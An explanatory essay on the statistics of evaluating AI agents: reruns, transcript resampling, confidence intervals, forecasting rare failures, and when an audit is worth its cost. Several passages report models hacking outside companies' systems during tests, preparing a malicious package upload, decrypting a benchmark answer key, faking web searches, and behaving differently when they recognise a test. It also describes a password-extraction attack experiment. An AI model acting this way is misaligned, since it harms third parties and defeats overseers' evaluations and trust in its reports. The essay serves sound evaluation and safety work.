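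The same formula gives the number of reruns needed to exclude a failure rate. By convention, a tester who sees no failures in k reruns can exclude a failure rate of p with 95% confidence if that rate would produce k clean reruns no more than 5% of the time. That requires (1 − p)^k ≤ 0.05, or k ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

| Failure rate | Chance that ten reruns are all clean | Clean reruns needed to exclude it with 95% confidence |
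|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

Ten clean reruns are good evidence that the agent does not fail half the time, but they exclude only failure rates above about 26%. If the failure is a privacy breach, a much lower rate could still be serious.

The calculation depends on the runs being independent, and often they aren't. At temperature zero, Larsen's Llama model gave exactly the same answer with all five seeds for 73% of the requests. Running such a request 59 times would provide no more evidence than running it once. Runs that share a database or a website can also affect each other, as may have happened in the four runs that attacked the same company. Even 299 independent clean reruns cover only the test case that the tester repeated, so they don't show how the model would handle a customer who shares a name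 with someone else.

Fifty-nine short conversations with a customer-service agent take little time to run, but the agent runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each. Rerunning even the shortest of them 59 times in full would take about 590 hours of running time.

### Restarting a run partway through

Resampling is an alternative that takes fewer resources. The tester picks a point in the transcript, usually just before the model did something important. They restart the model there many times and count how often it acts the same way. Anthropic used this method on its incident transcripts. A second model simulated the tools' outputs so each restarted run could continue for several steps, and a grader model judged what happened.

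A single reassuring run can be misleading, as the results for an internal research model show. During its test, the model had broken into outside companies' systems, apparently believing they were part of the exercise. It then recognised the name of a real company, declared that company out of scope and stopped. When Anthropic restarted it from that point and let it take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of the resampled runs and carried on with the attack in most of the others. Someone who read only the original transcript might wrongly conclude that the model stops once it realises its target is real.

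The model could still stop in most longer runs. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every stretch of ten actions, it would stop within 200 actions about 68% of the time (1 − 0.945^20). If its choices were strongly correlated, so that a run that continued once tended to keep going, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

Resampling can also show that a mistake was typical. Earlier in the same run, the model had spent a long time trying to work out whether it was on the real internet and wrongly decided that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic replayed this part of the run, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time. Its later recovery was rare, but the transcript alone did not show that the error was common and the recovery was not.

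A tester can look for causes by editing the transcript before restarting. The research model never stopped when Anthropic replaced the real company's name with an invented one, and it always stopped when Anthropic began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real. A neutral opening statement also raised the stopping rate, from 5.5% to 14%, so some of the effect of any inserted text may come from the interruption rather than the content.

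The same method revealed different causes in other models. For Claude Opus 4.7, the missing information was whether it had permission. The model had attacked a company that it knew to be real, and it did so again in about 69% of resamples. Adding a record that showed the business was years old barely changed the rate, which was about 67%. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and most of the remaining cases involved only harmless reading of pages. A direct note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

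When Claude Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading a malicious software package, evidence that the target was real raised the share of resamples in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% either way. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when given immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when given three turns earlier. A tester who restarts the model at a slightly different point can therefore get a very different rate.

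The choice of transcript matters just as much. Anthropic also restarted newer models from the older models' transcripts, just before a harmful step. Claude Opus 5 declined to take the next step in every resample from the Mythos 5 transcript, but almost never declined when restarted from the research model's transcript. An evaluator with only one of these transcripts would have formed a confident and possibly quite wrong opinion of Opus 5.

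A resampling rate is not a failure rate for the model in general. The restarted model starts with everything earlier in the transcript, including bad behaviour that it may continue. The simulated tool outputs may be unrealistic, and the grader can be wrong. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between edited and unedited versions of a transcript than in the absolute percentages. Taking more samples from the same point also helps less than it appears to, because the samples share one history. Restarting from several points, and from several transcripts if they exist, is usually more informative.

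### A rule against retesting until something passes

A tester who reruns a failed test until it passes, and then reports the pass, can clear almost any agent. An agent that fails half the time has an 87.5% chance of passing at least one of three reruns, and even one that fails 90% of the time has a 65% chance of passing at least one of ten.

Drug manufacturers had the same temptation, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses in detail in *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022). The guidance covers chemical tests in which a drug sample falls outside its permitted limits. It is not binding, but it explains binding regulations that require an investigation of every such result. A March 2026 copy of the FDA's website lists the May 2022 revision as the final version.

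FDA inspectors had found firms that repeated a test until they got a pass and then disregarded the failures, a practice the agency calls "testing into compliance". Its guidance tells firms to do the following instead:

- Look for a laboratory error first, while the original test material is still available.
- Write down the maximum number of retests in advance, and do not change it in response to the results.
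- Often, have a second, equally experienced analyst do the retest.
- If no error turns up, keep the original failure and report it alongside every retest.

The FDA also warns firms not to average the original failure with the retests. Suppose a drug must contain between 90% and 110% of its stated strength. Results of 89, 90 and 91 average 90, which passes, although the retests tend to confirm that the batch is weak. Results of 80, 85 and 105 also average 90, but suggest that the measurements may be unreliable.

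Once a failure is confirmed, the firm must investigate other batches and products that may share the cause, even if it throws the bad batch away. If the batch is already on the market, a firm with an approved drug application must generally alert the FDA within three working days unless it has shown the result to be invalid.

Much of this applies to AI evaluation. An evaluator can fix the number of reruns beforehand, report all of them and give the transcripts to a second grader. Laboratories also measure a known reference substance at intervals to detect drift in their instruments. An evaluator could similarly mix in test cases whose results have long been steady.

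The analogy fails because a clean retest means something different for an AI model. In one of the FDA's examples, a sample measures 89.5%, just below the limit, and seven retests all fall between 98.8% and 99.1%. The firm finds no laboratory error or production problem, and the batch's other tests are normal. After a full investigation, the firm might reasonably release the batch. The retests support that decision because they use the same well-mixed material, which has one true strength. When seven precise measurements of it agree, the original 89.5% was probably a bad measurement.

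A model's outputs can vary from run to run, and none of them is its single true answer. If the transcript is genuine and the grader was right, the agent did disclose the address, and clean reruns don't make that a measurement error. An agent that fails 5% of the time would still pass seven reruns in a row about 70% of the time (0.95^7).

The FDA's approach to some drug tests fits models better. When a firm tests whether every tablet in a batch contains the right dose, it is trying to measure the variation between tablets. The FDA says statistical tests for outliers are inappropriate for this kind of test, because a strange result may be an accurate reading of an uneven product.

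## What one failure says about the failure rate

Suppose the company has checked the transcript from the running example and confirmed that the agent disclosed another customer's record. The agent failed one of 100 test cases, so the obvious estimate of its failure rate is 1%, but agents with much lower or much higher failure rates could easily have produced the same result.

### One failure in 100

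A 95% confidence interval is a range of failure rates that fit the result reasonably well. The exact method, named after the statisticians Clopper and Pearson, excludes any rate that would give less than a 2.5% chance of seeing at least as many failures as were observed, or less than a 2.5% chance of seeing at most that many.

- The lower end is the rate at which 100 cases would produce at least one failure only 2.5% of the time. Solving 1 − (1 − p)^100 = 0.025 gives p ≈ 0.025%.
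- The upper end is the rate at which 100 cases would produce one failure or none only 2.5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^100 + 100p(1 − p)^99 = 0.025 gives p ≈ 5.4%. The first term is the chance of no failures, and the second is the chance of exactly one, which could come in any of the 100 cases.

The result is therefore consistent with an agent that fails anywhere from once in about 4,000 conversations to once in 18. A common shortcut, taking about two standard errors either side of the estimate, would give a range from −1%, which is impossible, to 3%, which is much too low.

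The 95% means that, over many evaluations, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. The probability that this particular agent's rate lies in its interval may be different, because it also depends on how likely a defect was before the test.

### No failures in 100

If the agent had passed all 100 cases, the formula for clean reruns would let us rule out only failure rates above 2.95%, with 95% confidence. The rule of three is a quick way to approximate this upper bound as 3/n after n cases with no failures. It works because (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np) when p is small, and e^(−np) falls to 5% when np is about 3.

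| Result | Failure rates that fit, at 95% confidence | Failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0 to 3.0% | 0 to 29,500 |
| 1 of 100 | 0.025% to 5.4% | 250 to 54,500 |
| 0 of 1,000 | 0 to 0.30% | 0 to 3,000 |
| 10 of 1,000 | 0.48% to 1.8% | 4,800 to 18,300 |

The rule of three puts the whole 5% chance of error at the upper end. Calculated the same way, one failure in 100 raises the upper bound only from 3.0% to 4.7%. A company that could not tolerate a disclosure rate of 4.7% should already have been uneasy about 3%. The failure matters more for the lower bound, which is now above zero.

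### From test cases to real conversations

If the agent handles a million conversations a day, the interval runs from about 250 to 54,500 disclosures a day. This is only correct if the 100 test cases are like a random sample of those conversations, and they usually aren't. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) gives three reasons. Test suites can be too narrow to cover every use that causes failures. Evaluators choose many prompts because they are difficult or likely to make the model misbehave. Models can also recognise a test and behave differently. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations.

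An evaluator can easily work out the effect of selecting hard cases if they know how common those cases are. Suppose that 20 of the company's 100 test cases involve customers with the same name, but only one in 1,000 real conversations does, and that the disclosure happened in one of the 20. The estimated failure rate is then 5% for those conversations and zero for the rest. Across a million conversations, the estimate drops from 10,000 disclosures to 50. The upper bound hardly improves, though, because 80 clean ordinary cases can rule out only failure rates above 3.7%.

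A developer with records of real use can avoid much of this problem. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next response. A grader model looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and they used the share of responses showing each kind as the forecast for the new model. For kinds whose real rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change 84% of the time.

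The simulation's estimates of the rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. But even a perfect simulation of a million conversations would have about a 90% chance of missing a failure that happens once in 10 million.

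### Looking at many tests

Evaluators usually run many tests and then investigate the strangest results. Some results will look strange by chance. If each of 1,000 independent tests has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable overall chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the overall chance below 5% with 1,000 tests, the evaluator would investigate a result only if the probability of it arising by chance were below 0.005%. The correction works even if the tests aren't independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances.

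This correction is appropriate for deciding whether a rate has changed. Suppose an agent's old version failed in 1% of runs in each of 1,000 categories, and the company runs the new version 20 times in each. In one category, the new version fails three times. Even if the failure rate hasn't changed, each category has about a 0.1% chance of three or more failures, so the company should expect to see this in about one of the 1,000 categories. With the correction, it would investigate a category only after four or more failures, which have a probability of about 0.004%. The company loses little by waiting for a fourth failure, especially if it can run more cases.

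The same correction would be a mistake for a severe failure. A single failure in 20 runs would meet the 0.005% threshold only if the evaluator already knew that the normal failure rate was below about one in 400,000. Nobody could establish that with 20 runs per category, so in practice the correction would dismiss every isolated failure, including the disclosure of a customer's address. The correction helps evaluators avoid mistaking chance variation for a change in the failure rate, but they don't need it to tell whether the agent disclosed the address, because they can read the transcript.

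A company with too many alarms to investigate fully has less drastic options. It can divide the 5% unequally, for example by giving ten tests for severe failures 0.4% each and the other 990 tests about 0.001% each. It has to choose these shares before seeing the results. It can also retest a suspicious category with new cases. The retest is a single test chosen in advance, so it needs no correction for the other 999.

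Looking at many tests also distorts estimates of the failure rate. Suppose an agent fails 0.01% of the time on each of 1,000 tests, and each test has 100 cases. About ten tests will show a failure. If an evaluator calculates intervals only for those ten, each interval will start at 0.025%, above the true rate. Pooling all the tests gives ten failures in 100,000 cases, which is the correct 0.01%. Pooling makes sense here because the tests measure the same kind of failure. If the failures were unrelated, a low average would be little evidence about the rate of any one of them.

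### Repeated runs of the same case

The calculations so far assume that each result comes from a different, independent case. As with clean reruns, repeated runs of one case mostly measure that case. Statisticians call this problem clustering.

Rewording a prompt can greatly change how often a model fails. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword each of 309 harmful questions in 25 ways that were not meant to trick the model under test. One question asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Microsoft's model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording and a 19% chance with the most dangerous rewording. An evaluator who ran the original wording 100 times would almost certainly see no failures. The rule of three would then give an upper bound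 of 3%, which is correct for the original wording but far too low for the most dangerous one.

A standard formula shows how much information clustered runs provide. If an evaluator runs each case m times, for n runs in total, they are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. Here ρ is the correlation between runs of the same case. It is 0 if the choice of case makes no difference and 1 if every run of a case gives the same result. With ρ = 0.5, ten runs of each of ten cases are worth about 18 independent cases, and 100 runs of one case are worth about two. Cases that an evaluator writes from one template can be correlated in the same way, even though no two prompts are identical.

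An evaluator who wants to estimate the average failure rate from a fixed number of runs should use as many different cases as possible. Repeated runs of the same case help show which cases are risky. Angell and colleagues gave five small models 313 harmful questions and took one answer to each at temperature zero. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

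A grader model labelled all the answers, and the second figure is very sensitive to its errors. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, grading errors alone will give about 63% of questions at least one "harmful" answer. Even so, the gap is consistent with Larsen's finding that refusals change between runs.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

A run only shows whether the model failed. The probability of failure is more informative, because it lets an evaluator tell which of two inputs is more likely to cause a failure even if neither has yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, use these probabilities to forecast failures in a deployment much larger than the test (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025).

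The first step is to measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that this one query produces the behaviour of interest. One way is to run the query many times and count how often the behaviour appears. Another is to choose a specific harmful sentence and calculate the probability that the model would write it. This takes much less compute, because it needs only a single pass through the model, and it can measure probabilities far too small to find by sampling. However, it misses harmful answers that are worded differently.

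The next step is to look only at the highest probabilities, since the riskiest queries often account for much of the danger. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest probability roughly estimates the level that one query in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth highest the level that one in 100 reaches. Jones and colleagues want to know the level that one query in 100,000 or a million reaches.

To extrapolate, they convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. They then plot the score against the logarithm of S, the share of queries with a higher score. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts that for a broad class of distributions the highest scores will lie close to a straight line:

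log S = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To make a forecast for a deployment of n queries, they set S to 1/n and solve for ψ, which gives −(log n + b)/a. They then convert this value back into a probability.

Along the line, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the company measures 1,000 test conversations and finds that one in 100 has at least a 10^−6 chance of causing a disclosure, while one in 1,000 has at least a 10^−4 chance. In base 10, −log p has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, and the forecast divides it by 1.5 again for each further tenfold increase in queries.

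| Share of conversations at least this risky | Chance of a disclosure in one run | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability in the deployment, which is about 6.5% in this example for a million conversations. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once:

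1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is very dangerous. In the example, the probabilities on the line add up to slightly more than one expected disclosure across a million conversations, so the chance of at least one is roughly 70%. The 1,000 test conversations would almost certainly have shown none.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used another model to write 100,000 queries for each substance, fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with measurements from up to 90,000 others. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst-query risk for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value, compared with 72% across all settings.

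A factor of ten either way is a wide margin, and some errors were much larger. The average error in the worst-query risk was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line fit. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

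The method also worked on a different kind of behaviour. Jones and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, using system prompts that gave it various jobs and personalities. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. They acknowledge that choosing an answer from a list may not predict what an agent would do with real tools.

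None of the tests extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test conversations to a billion real ones would mean extrapolating by six. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, but nobody has measured enough queries to check.

### When the line bends or the test misses something

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines two sources of error in the forecast. The first is the assumption that the line stays straight beyond the highest test scores. If the scores start to rise faster than the line, the forecast will be too low, and if they level off, it will be too high. The second is random error from fitting a line to so few points. Schwarzer and Niekum show that with the ten highest scores this error tends to push the forecast up, which may help explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they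 underestimated.

The other assumption is that the test includes the kinds of query that will be riskiest in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum built a case where this assumption usually fails. They told a model to keep a password secret and tested it with prompts meant to extract the password, 0.32% of which used an especially effective kind of attack. A test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of including none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 has about a 94% chance of including at least one. When the test includes none, its scores come only from weaker attacks, and no line fitted to them can reveal the stronger kind.

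Forecasts were also wrong on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all 11 models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60. The forecasts extrapolated from a test set of 250 prompts to a simulated deployment of only 2,050. An offensive first word is a narrow measure of harm, but consistent underestimates on real prompts are a good reason to distrust a reassuring forecast.

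An anomalous result may be a sign that the second assumption has failed. In the running example, the company could run all 100 test cases many times and compare the failing case's score with a line through the next highest scores. If the score is close to the line, the forecast is at least plausible. If it is far above the line, the case may be the test's only example of a rare and dangerous kind of input, and the company would need more inputs of that kind before forecasting anything. The highest score varies a lot by chance, so a gap is only weak evidence that the assumption has failed.

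Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that its riskiest scores fall closer to the line. In the password experiment, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much less likely. They tested the method only on models with at most 8 billion parameters. They warn that a model trained on a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer. For example, it might leak the password later in its reply, so they checked longer replies separately.

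### Cheaper ways to measure rare failures

Measuring elicitation probabilities by sampling takes many runs. If the company ran each of its 100 test cases 500 times, it would need 50,000 runs and would still probably see no failures in a case that fails once in 10,000 runs. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of runs needed. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, and sample from that version. They then weight each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would have written it, divided by the probability that the unsafe version would. The sum of the weights divided by the total number of samples gives an estimate of the original model's failure rate. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, but it needs access to the model's internals, which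 most outside testers don't have.

Angell and colleagues used these estimates to forecast the worst-query risk, and the forecasts matched closely. But their test was easier than a real deployment. They randomly split 7,725 reworded questions, 25 versions of each of 309 originals, into a test set and a deployment set, so nearly every original probably had versions in both. The result is evidence that the method can forecast risk for new wordings of familiar questions, but much weaker evidence that it can do so for new questions.

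*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare failure directly instead of extrapolating to it. The method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. To estimate how often a model writes an extremely long response, the researchers find the prompts that produce the longest responses, search near them for prompts that produce longer ones, and repeat. If one in ten prompts passes at each of four stages, the final event has a probability of 0.1^4, or one in 10,000. The method needs only the model's responses and as few as 200 queries. But it generates its prompts from random numbers, so Eshra and colleagues caution that the probabilities are useful for comparing models and do not estimate how often users would see the behaviour.

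## Weighing the cost of an audit against the cost of a missed defect

The company in the running example needs more than an estimate of the failure rate to decide whether to investigate further. It also has to ask how much harm a defect could do, how likely an audit is to find it in time, and what the audit would cost.

### The decision rule

A wider audit is worth its cost when

P × D × L > C

- P is the probability that a systemic defect lies behind the failure.
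- D is the chance that the audit finds the defect in time, if there is one.
- L is the loss that people then avoid, including people outside the company.
- C is the cost of the audit, including any delay to a release.

Dividing both sides by D × L gives the threshold, C / (D × L). The audit pays if P is higher than that.

The rule resembles a test for negligence in American law. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner was partly to blame for the loss of its barge. The barge had broken loose from a New York pier and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller punctured it. The barge's attendant, who had gone ashore 21 hours earlier, could not have stopped it from breaking loose, but he would have found the leak, and two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat. Hand reasoned that an owner must take a precaution if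 the burden of taking it is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the injury. He held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

Hand's formula has no separate term for D. Hand could assume that an attendant would notice a sinking barge, but an audit of an AI system can easily miss a defect.

### The running example in numbers

All the inputs below are invented. A real company would have to estimate its own, and some of its estimates would be little better than guesses.

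Suppose the company sorts its test cases into types, such as a customer asking about an order after giving only a name. Experience with earlier agents suggests that a systemic defect affects 5% of case types, so P for a given type is 5% before any test. Affected types fail in 30% of runs, and the others fail in 1% for unrelated reasons.

If 10,000 case types are each run once, the 500 affected types produce 150 failures and the other 9,500 produce 95. Affected types account for 150 of the 245 failures, so one failure raises P, the probability that the case type is affected, from 5% to 61%.

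The company reruns the failing case ten times, and it passes every time. An affected type has only a 2.8% chance of passing all ten reruns (0.7^10), compared with about 90% for an unaffected type (0.99^10). About 4 of the 150 affected types and 86 of the 95 unaffected types would pass, so P falls to 4.7%.

If the audit costs 200,000 dollars, the avoidable loss is 10 million, and the audit has a 50% chance of finding the defect in time, the threshold for P is 4%. The audit's expected benefit is now 235,000 dollars, only 35,000 more than its cost. Straight after the failure, when P was 61%, the expected benefit was about 3.1 million.

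An eleventh clean rerun would lower P to 3.4% and reverse the decision, so a manager who wanted to avoid the audit could ask for one more. Ten reruns was also a poor choice because no result could have changed the decision. P stays above the threshold even if all ten are clean, and a single failure would have raised it to 68%. Twenty clean reruns would have lowered P to about 0.15%.

The starting probability of 5% is also above the threshold, so with these inputs the company should audit even a case type it has never tested. A single pass lowers P to 3.6%, which is below the threshold. A case type with one failure and ten passes is therefore still more suspicious than one with a single pass.

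### How the inputs change the answer

Each row of the table changes one input and leaves the others as they were.

| Changed input | P after one failure | P after ten clean reruns | Threshold | Audit after the reruns? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 4.7% | 4% | Yes, narrowly |
| A defect affects 1% of case types, not 5% | 23% | 0.9% | 4% | No |
| Affected types fail in 10% of runs, not 30% | 34% | 17% | 4% | Yes |
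| Other types fail in 0.1% of runs, not 1% | 94% | 31% | 4% | Yes |
| L is 1 million, not 10 million | 61% | 4.7% | 40% | No |
| D is 0.25, not 0.5 | 61% | 4.7% | 8% | No |
| C is 1 million, not 200,000 | 61% | 4.7% | 20% | No |

In every row, P after one failure is above the threshold, so the company would audit if it had to decide at once. The decision is in doubt only because the reruns were clean.

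In the third row, more suspicion remains after the reruns because the defect appears less often. An affected type would pass all ten reruns about 35% of the time, so clean reruns are weaker evidence against a defect.

A model that recognises tests creates the same problem. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a 2026 risk report in which Anthropic accepts that its models may notice evaluations more consistently than researchers believe. If the agent behaves better when it suspects a test, an affected type may fail 30% of the time with customers but much less often in the reruns. The company would then be wrong to let P fall all the way to 4.7%.

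L is probably the hardest input to estimate, because the failure rate is still very uncertain after one failure in 100 cases, and so is the harm from each disclosure. It can help to calculate the break-even value of L instead. With P at 4.7%, the audit is worth its cost if L is above about 8.5 million dollars, and judging whether the loss could plausibly be that large is easier than estimating it exactly.

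### Judging the inputs without numbers

Even a company that cannot put numbers on these terms can often tell whether a feature of the failure raises or lowers one of them.

Severity and reversibility both affect L. If the agent forgets a discount, the company can refund the customer. If it gives a woman's new address to an abusive former partner, nobody can take the information back.

A plausible shared cause raises P. If the transcript shows that the agent skipped the identity check, the agent could skip it in other cases too. A suspected cause also raises D, because the auditors know what to look for.

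Research on software testing suggests that shared causes are common even among failures that look random. Programmers call a test flaky if it can both pass and fail on the same code. In *Systemic Flakiness*, Parry, Hilton and colleagues (2025) studied 810 flaky tests from open-source Java projects, using records of 10,000 runs of each project's tests. They grouped tests that tended to fail together, based on how often both tests in a pair failed when at least one did. About 75% of the flaky tests belonged to a group, and the groups averaged 13.5 tests. The main causes were network problems and unstable external services.

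Some of those tests may have failed together by chance, as Parry and colleagues acknowledge, and few AI evaluators have 10,000 runs to compare. But an evaluator can check whether failed runs happened at the same time, or used the same tool or server. If so, the failures may share a cause in the test environment, which is useful to know before auditing the model.

Novelty also raises P. If healthy agents almost never do something, seeing it once is much stronger evidence of a defect, as in the table row where unaffected types fail in only 0.1% of runs. Claude Opus 4.6's decryption of a benchmark's answer key was new to Anthropic, and it turned out not to be isolated. But a behaviour can seem new only because nobody has looked for it.

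Exposure increases L. A defect in an agent that handles a million conversations a day does far more damage each day than the same defect in a trial with 50 employees. The US road-safety regulator used this reasoning when it investigated Waymo, whose cars cover long distances every week.

It also matters whether someone found the failure by luck. If the company's routine checks catch only one disclosure in ten, one known disclosure suggests about ten actual ones. That raises L, and it also raises P, because a clean record means little if the checks would have missed most failures. In the running example, the grader was looking for disclosures, so luck played little part. It would be more worrying if an employee had come across the disclosure while reading the transcript for some other reason.

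Good monitoring lowers L, since a monitor that blocks the next disclosure leaves less harm for an audit to prevent. An alert that arrives after the customer has read the address lowers L much less. The company also needs evidence that the monitor works. OpenAI tested a new monitoring system by replaying situations where an internal model had misbehaved. The system caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than had been caught before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. Replaying known incidents gives weaker evidence about how a monitor will handle new kinds of failure.

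### Waiting for a pattern

Some evaluators prefer to wait for a second or third failure before starting an audit. They can point out that most odd results turn out not to be defects, and that several failures reveal more about a cause than one does. Software companies have long faced a similar choice with flaky tests.

Google's experience with flaky tests shows why it is tempting to delay an audit. Micco (2016), in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, reported that about 1.5% of all test runs gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of tests were flaky to some degree. When a passing test began to fail, a flaky test was involved 84% of the time. The average project had about 1,000 tests and had to pass all of them before releasing its software, so it could expect around 15 false alarms each time it ran them. In a later post, Google reported that about 63,000 tests, less than 2%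 of the total, had a flaky run in one week. That figure covers only a week, so it is not directly comparable with the 16%.

Google let its programmers mark a test as flaky, so that the system reported a failure only after it had failed three times in a row. Micco called this "hardly a perfect solution", because it encouraged people to ignore flakiness and delayed the discovery of real faults. The rule would be much worse for an intermittent defect. In the running example, an affected case type fails in 30% of runs, so it would fail three times in a row only 2.7% of the time.

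The developers of Chromium, the open-source web browser, use a stricter version of this rule. Their system reruns a failed test up to five times, and if it passes once, the system labels it flaky and lets the software through. In *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*, Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2023) studied 1.8 million test failures from 10,000 consecutive Chromium builds and evaluated methods that predict from a test's code whether it is flaky. The flaky labels were correct 99.2% of the time, but developers who relied on them would have dismissed about 76% of the failures caused by real faults.

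Both figures can be true because flaky failures vastly outnumber real ones. A method can be right about nearly all the failures it dismisses as flaky and still dismiss most of the real ones. Haben and colleagues also found that tests with a record of flakiness revealed more than a third of the real faults, so a test's past false alarms are a poor reason to ignore its next failure.

The true losses may be larger, because the study counts a fault as real only if the test failed on every rerun. One of its example flaky tests sometimes uses up the graphics processor's memory and crashes it, which could presumably happen to a user too. In interviews for *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021), a developer described memory faults that colleagues had dismissed as flakiness until the faults appeared at customers' sites. It is unclear how often this happens.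 When a reader asked Google (2016) how many of its flaky results came from real faults, Google replied that it kept no accurate count.

There is even less reason to dismiss an intermittent failure in an AI agent. *AgentAssay* (2026), which presents a framework for testing agents, treats non-determinism as a property of the system under test, while traditional software engineers treat flakiness as a defect to eliminate. A flaky test of ordinary software often reflects a slow network or a badly written test, but an agent that occasionally discloses an address in testing will probably do so with customers too.

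Waiting for a second example works worst when failures are rare and catastrophic. Suppose an agent does something disastrous in one conversation out of 100,000, and the company sees it once in testing. If the company runs 100 test cases a week, it will wait about 19 years on average to see it again. If it releases the agent to handle a million conversations a day, it will have about ten more examples within a day, all with real customers.

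Waiting is often sensible for minor failures. If the agent forgets one discount, the company can log the error and look again after a few more. Little is lost in the meantime, and later cases may show what the errors have in common.

### Investigating every severe event at once

The opposite policy is to investigate every severe event without waiting for a repeat. This avoids the problem with rare catastrophes, but it can produce more alarms than people can take seriously.

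Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 intensive-care patients for 31 days. Of the 2,558,760 alarms, 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. Nurses with research training examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. Even true alarms often required no action. Of 168 true alarms for one dangerous rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

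Hospital staff who hear alarms all day stop responding, which is known as alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues describe a patient whose monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the patient's death.

Programmers have a similar worry. Gruber and Fraser (2022) questioned 335 developers and testers for *A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers* and found that they were more concerned about losing trust in test results than about the computing resources used to rerun flaky tests. In the decision rule, false alarms reduce D as well as adding to C, because an auditor who expects to find nothing is less likely to notice a real defect.

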